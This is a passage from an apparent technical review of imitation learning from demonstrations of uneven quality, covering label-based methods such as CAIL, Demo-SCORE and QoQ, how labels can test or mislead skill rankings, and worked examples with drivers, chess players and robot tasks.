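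Kim and colleagues suggest supplementing declared limits on shortfall with minimum gaps in performance between particular demonstrators, when someone knows those gaps. This makes the limits more informative by excluding rewards under which everyone performs almost equally well.

Trusted demonstrations fix one end of the line from good to poor behaviour. Suppose an instructor at the same crossings brakes early 60% of the time and midway 40% of the time. Greg's level must then be between 0 and 0.3 and Farah's between 0.71 and 0.8, which settles their order and nearly settles their levels. But if the instructor drives only on motorways, the method may again treat motorway driving as skill.

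*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews methods that use confidence ratings, or that treat some demonstrations as good and the rest as unlabelled. It notes that most existing methods measure quality coarsely, for example with one weight for a whole recording. Such a coarse rating doesn't show which decision was the mistake.

### Recent methods with few labels

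When good behaviour is rare, a few labels may miss it. If ten of 100 recordings are expert, five randomly chosen labels miss all ten 58% of the time. Cai and colleagues also tested CAIL, a method that learns from confidence labels, with labels for 5% of the recordings. On Walker2d, CAIL scored 2,024 with 10% expert data and 3,531 with 40%, close to the 3,537 of their own method.

Some newer methods don't require anyone to judge the demonstrations. Demo-SCORE, from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), trains a policy on all the recordings, lets it attempt the task and labels each attempt as a success or failure. A classifier learns to tell successes from failures and then filters the original demonstrations. This can find strategies that worked for a person but that the policy can't reproduce reliably, a problem annotators may not notice. However, it measures how useful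 a demonstration is for training, not how skilled the operator is, and a highly skilled operator might use such a strategy.

QoQ, from *Quality over Quantity* (2026), selects demonstrations with influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a policy. In a real-robot test of grasping a banana, policies trained on its selections succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative. In the paper's measurements of selection accuracy, QoQ kept as many demonstrations as there were successful ones. That number is also a quality label, although it doesn't show which demonstrations are good.

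### Using labels to test the assumptions

Labels can also show whether the model behind a ranking is wrong, if the observer has not already used them to fit it. Suppose a useless scoring model is right half the time. An expert checks five of the model's labels and swaps all its labels if most of the five are wrong. The swap guarantees that the model agrees with the expert on at least three of the five, and on average it will agree on 69% of them.

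The observer can test a model properly with fresh labels. If the observer requires at least 15 correct answers out of 20, a model with 86% accuracy passes about 95% of the time, and a model that does no better than chance passes only 2% of the time. But the items must include enough good behaviour. When 90% of behaviour is poor, a model that classifies everything as poor, as LEOS-IL did in one test on Ant, is right 90% of the time.

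The most informative items are those where rival explanations disagree. The records of Anna, David, Emma and Ben fit two explanations. In one, Emma and Ben share errors, and Anna is right 90% of the time and Emma 70%. In the other, Anna and David share errors, and Anna is right 66% of the time and Emma is always right.

Anna and Emma choose different moves in 34% of positions. Anna is right in 79% of those positions under the first account and in none under the second, so a single reliable label in her favour rules out the second account. Under the first account, two labels would both favour Emma only 4% of the time. When Anna and Emma agree, they are right at least 95% of the time under both accounts, so labels there do little to distinguish the accounts.

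The same approach is needed for shared habits. The chess club's habit is wrong in 20% of positions, so an observer who labels five random positions will miss all of these about a third of the time. If the observer instead labels positions where the expert departs from the habit, the first label will show that the expert is right. If everyone in the club follows the habit, there are no disagreements to label, and the observer has to choose positions using outside knowledge.

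Comparing predicted with observed quality can also reveal errors in the predicted levels even when the demonstrators are ranked correctly. For the best low-skill demonstrator on Ant, LEOS-IL predicted that 25% of behaviour was good, but the true share was 15%. A random sample of 100 labelled pairs would on average show this ten-point gap, which is a little over twice the standard error.

The result of a test on one kind of mistake may not apply to another. When Bedi added tremor, noise and similar disturbances to simulated demonstrations, the score based on the spread of actions ranked every defective recording above every sound one. One label could have corrected this by showing that the score needed to be reversed. But when the defect was opening the gripper too early, the same score did little better than chance, whether or not it was reversed.

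### When labels mislead

Labels can set a score's direction wrongly if they measure something other than skill. Bassi found that a shorter path identified the better of two robomimic operators 78% of the time on the can task. Yet in the recordings of deliberate successes and failures, the shorter path was almost always the failure. An observer who used those success labels to decide whether short paths are good would treat longer paths as better and rank the worse operators first.

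Raters can also share the demonstrators' mistakes. If another member of the chess club labels the disputed positions, they will mark the expert's moves as wrong and seem to confirm the false ranking. Asking more members does not help. If five raters are each right 86% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2% of the time when their errors are independent, but 14% of the time when they all make the same errors. Raters from outside the club, or the results of games played from those positions, would be a better check.

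Even accurate raters may value different things. In the driving example, whether the fast or the careful driver ranks higher depends on how much weight the rater gives to safety at crossings. A passenger in a hurry might put the fast driver first, while a pedestrian would probably put the careful driver first. Each could label hundreds of recordings consistently, and they would still disagree about who is more skilled.
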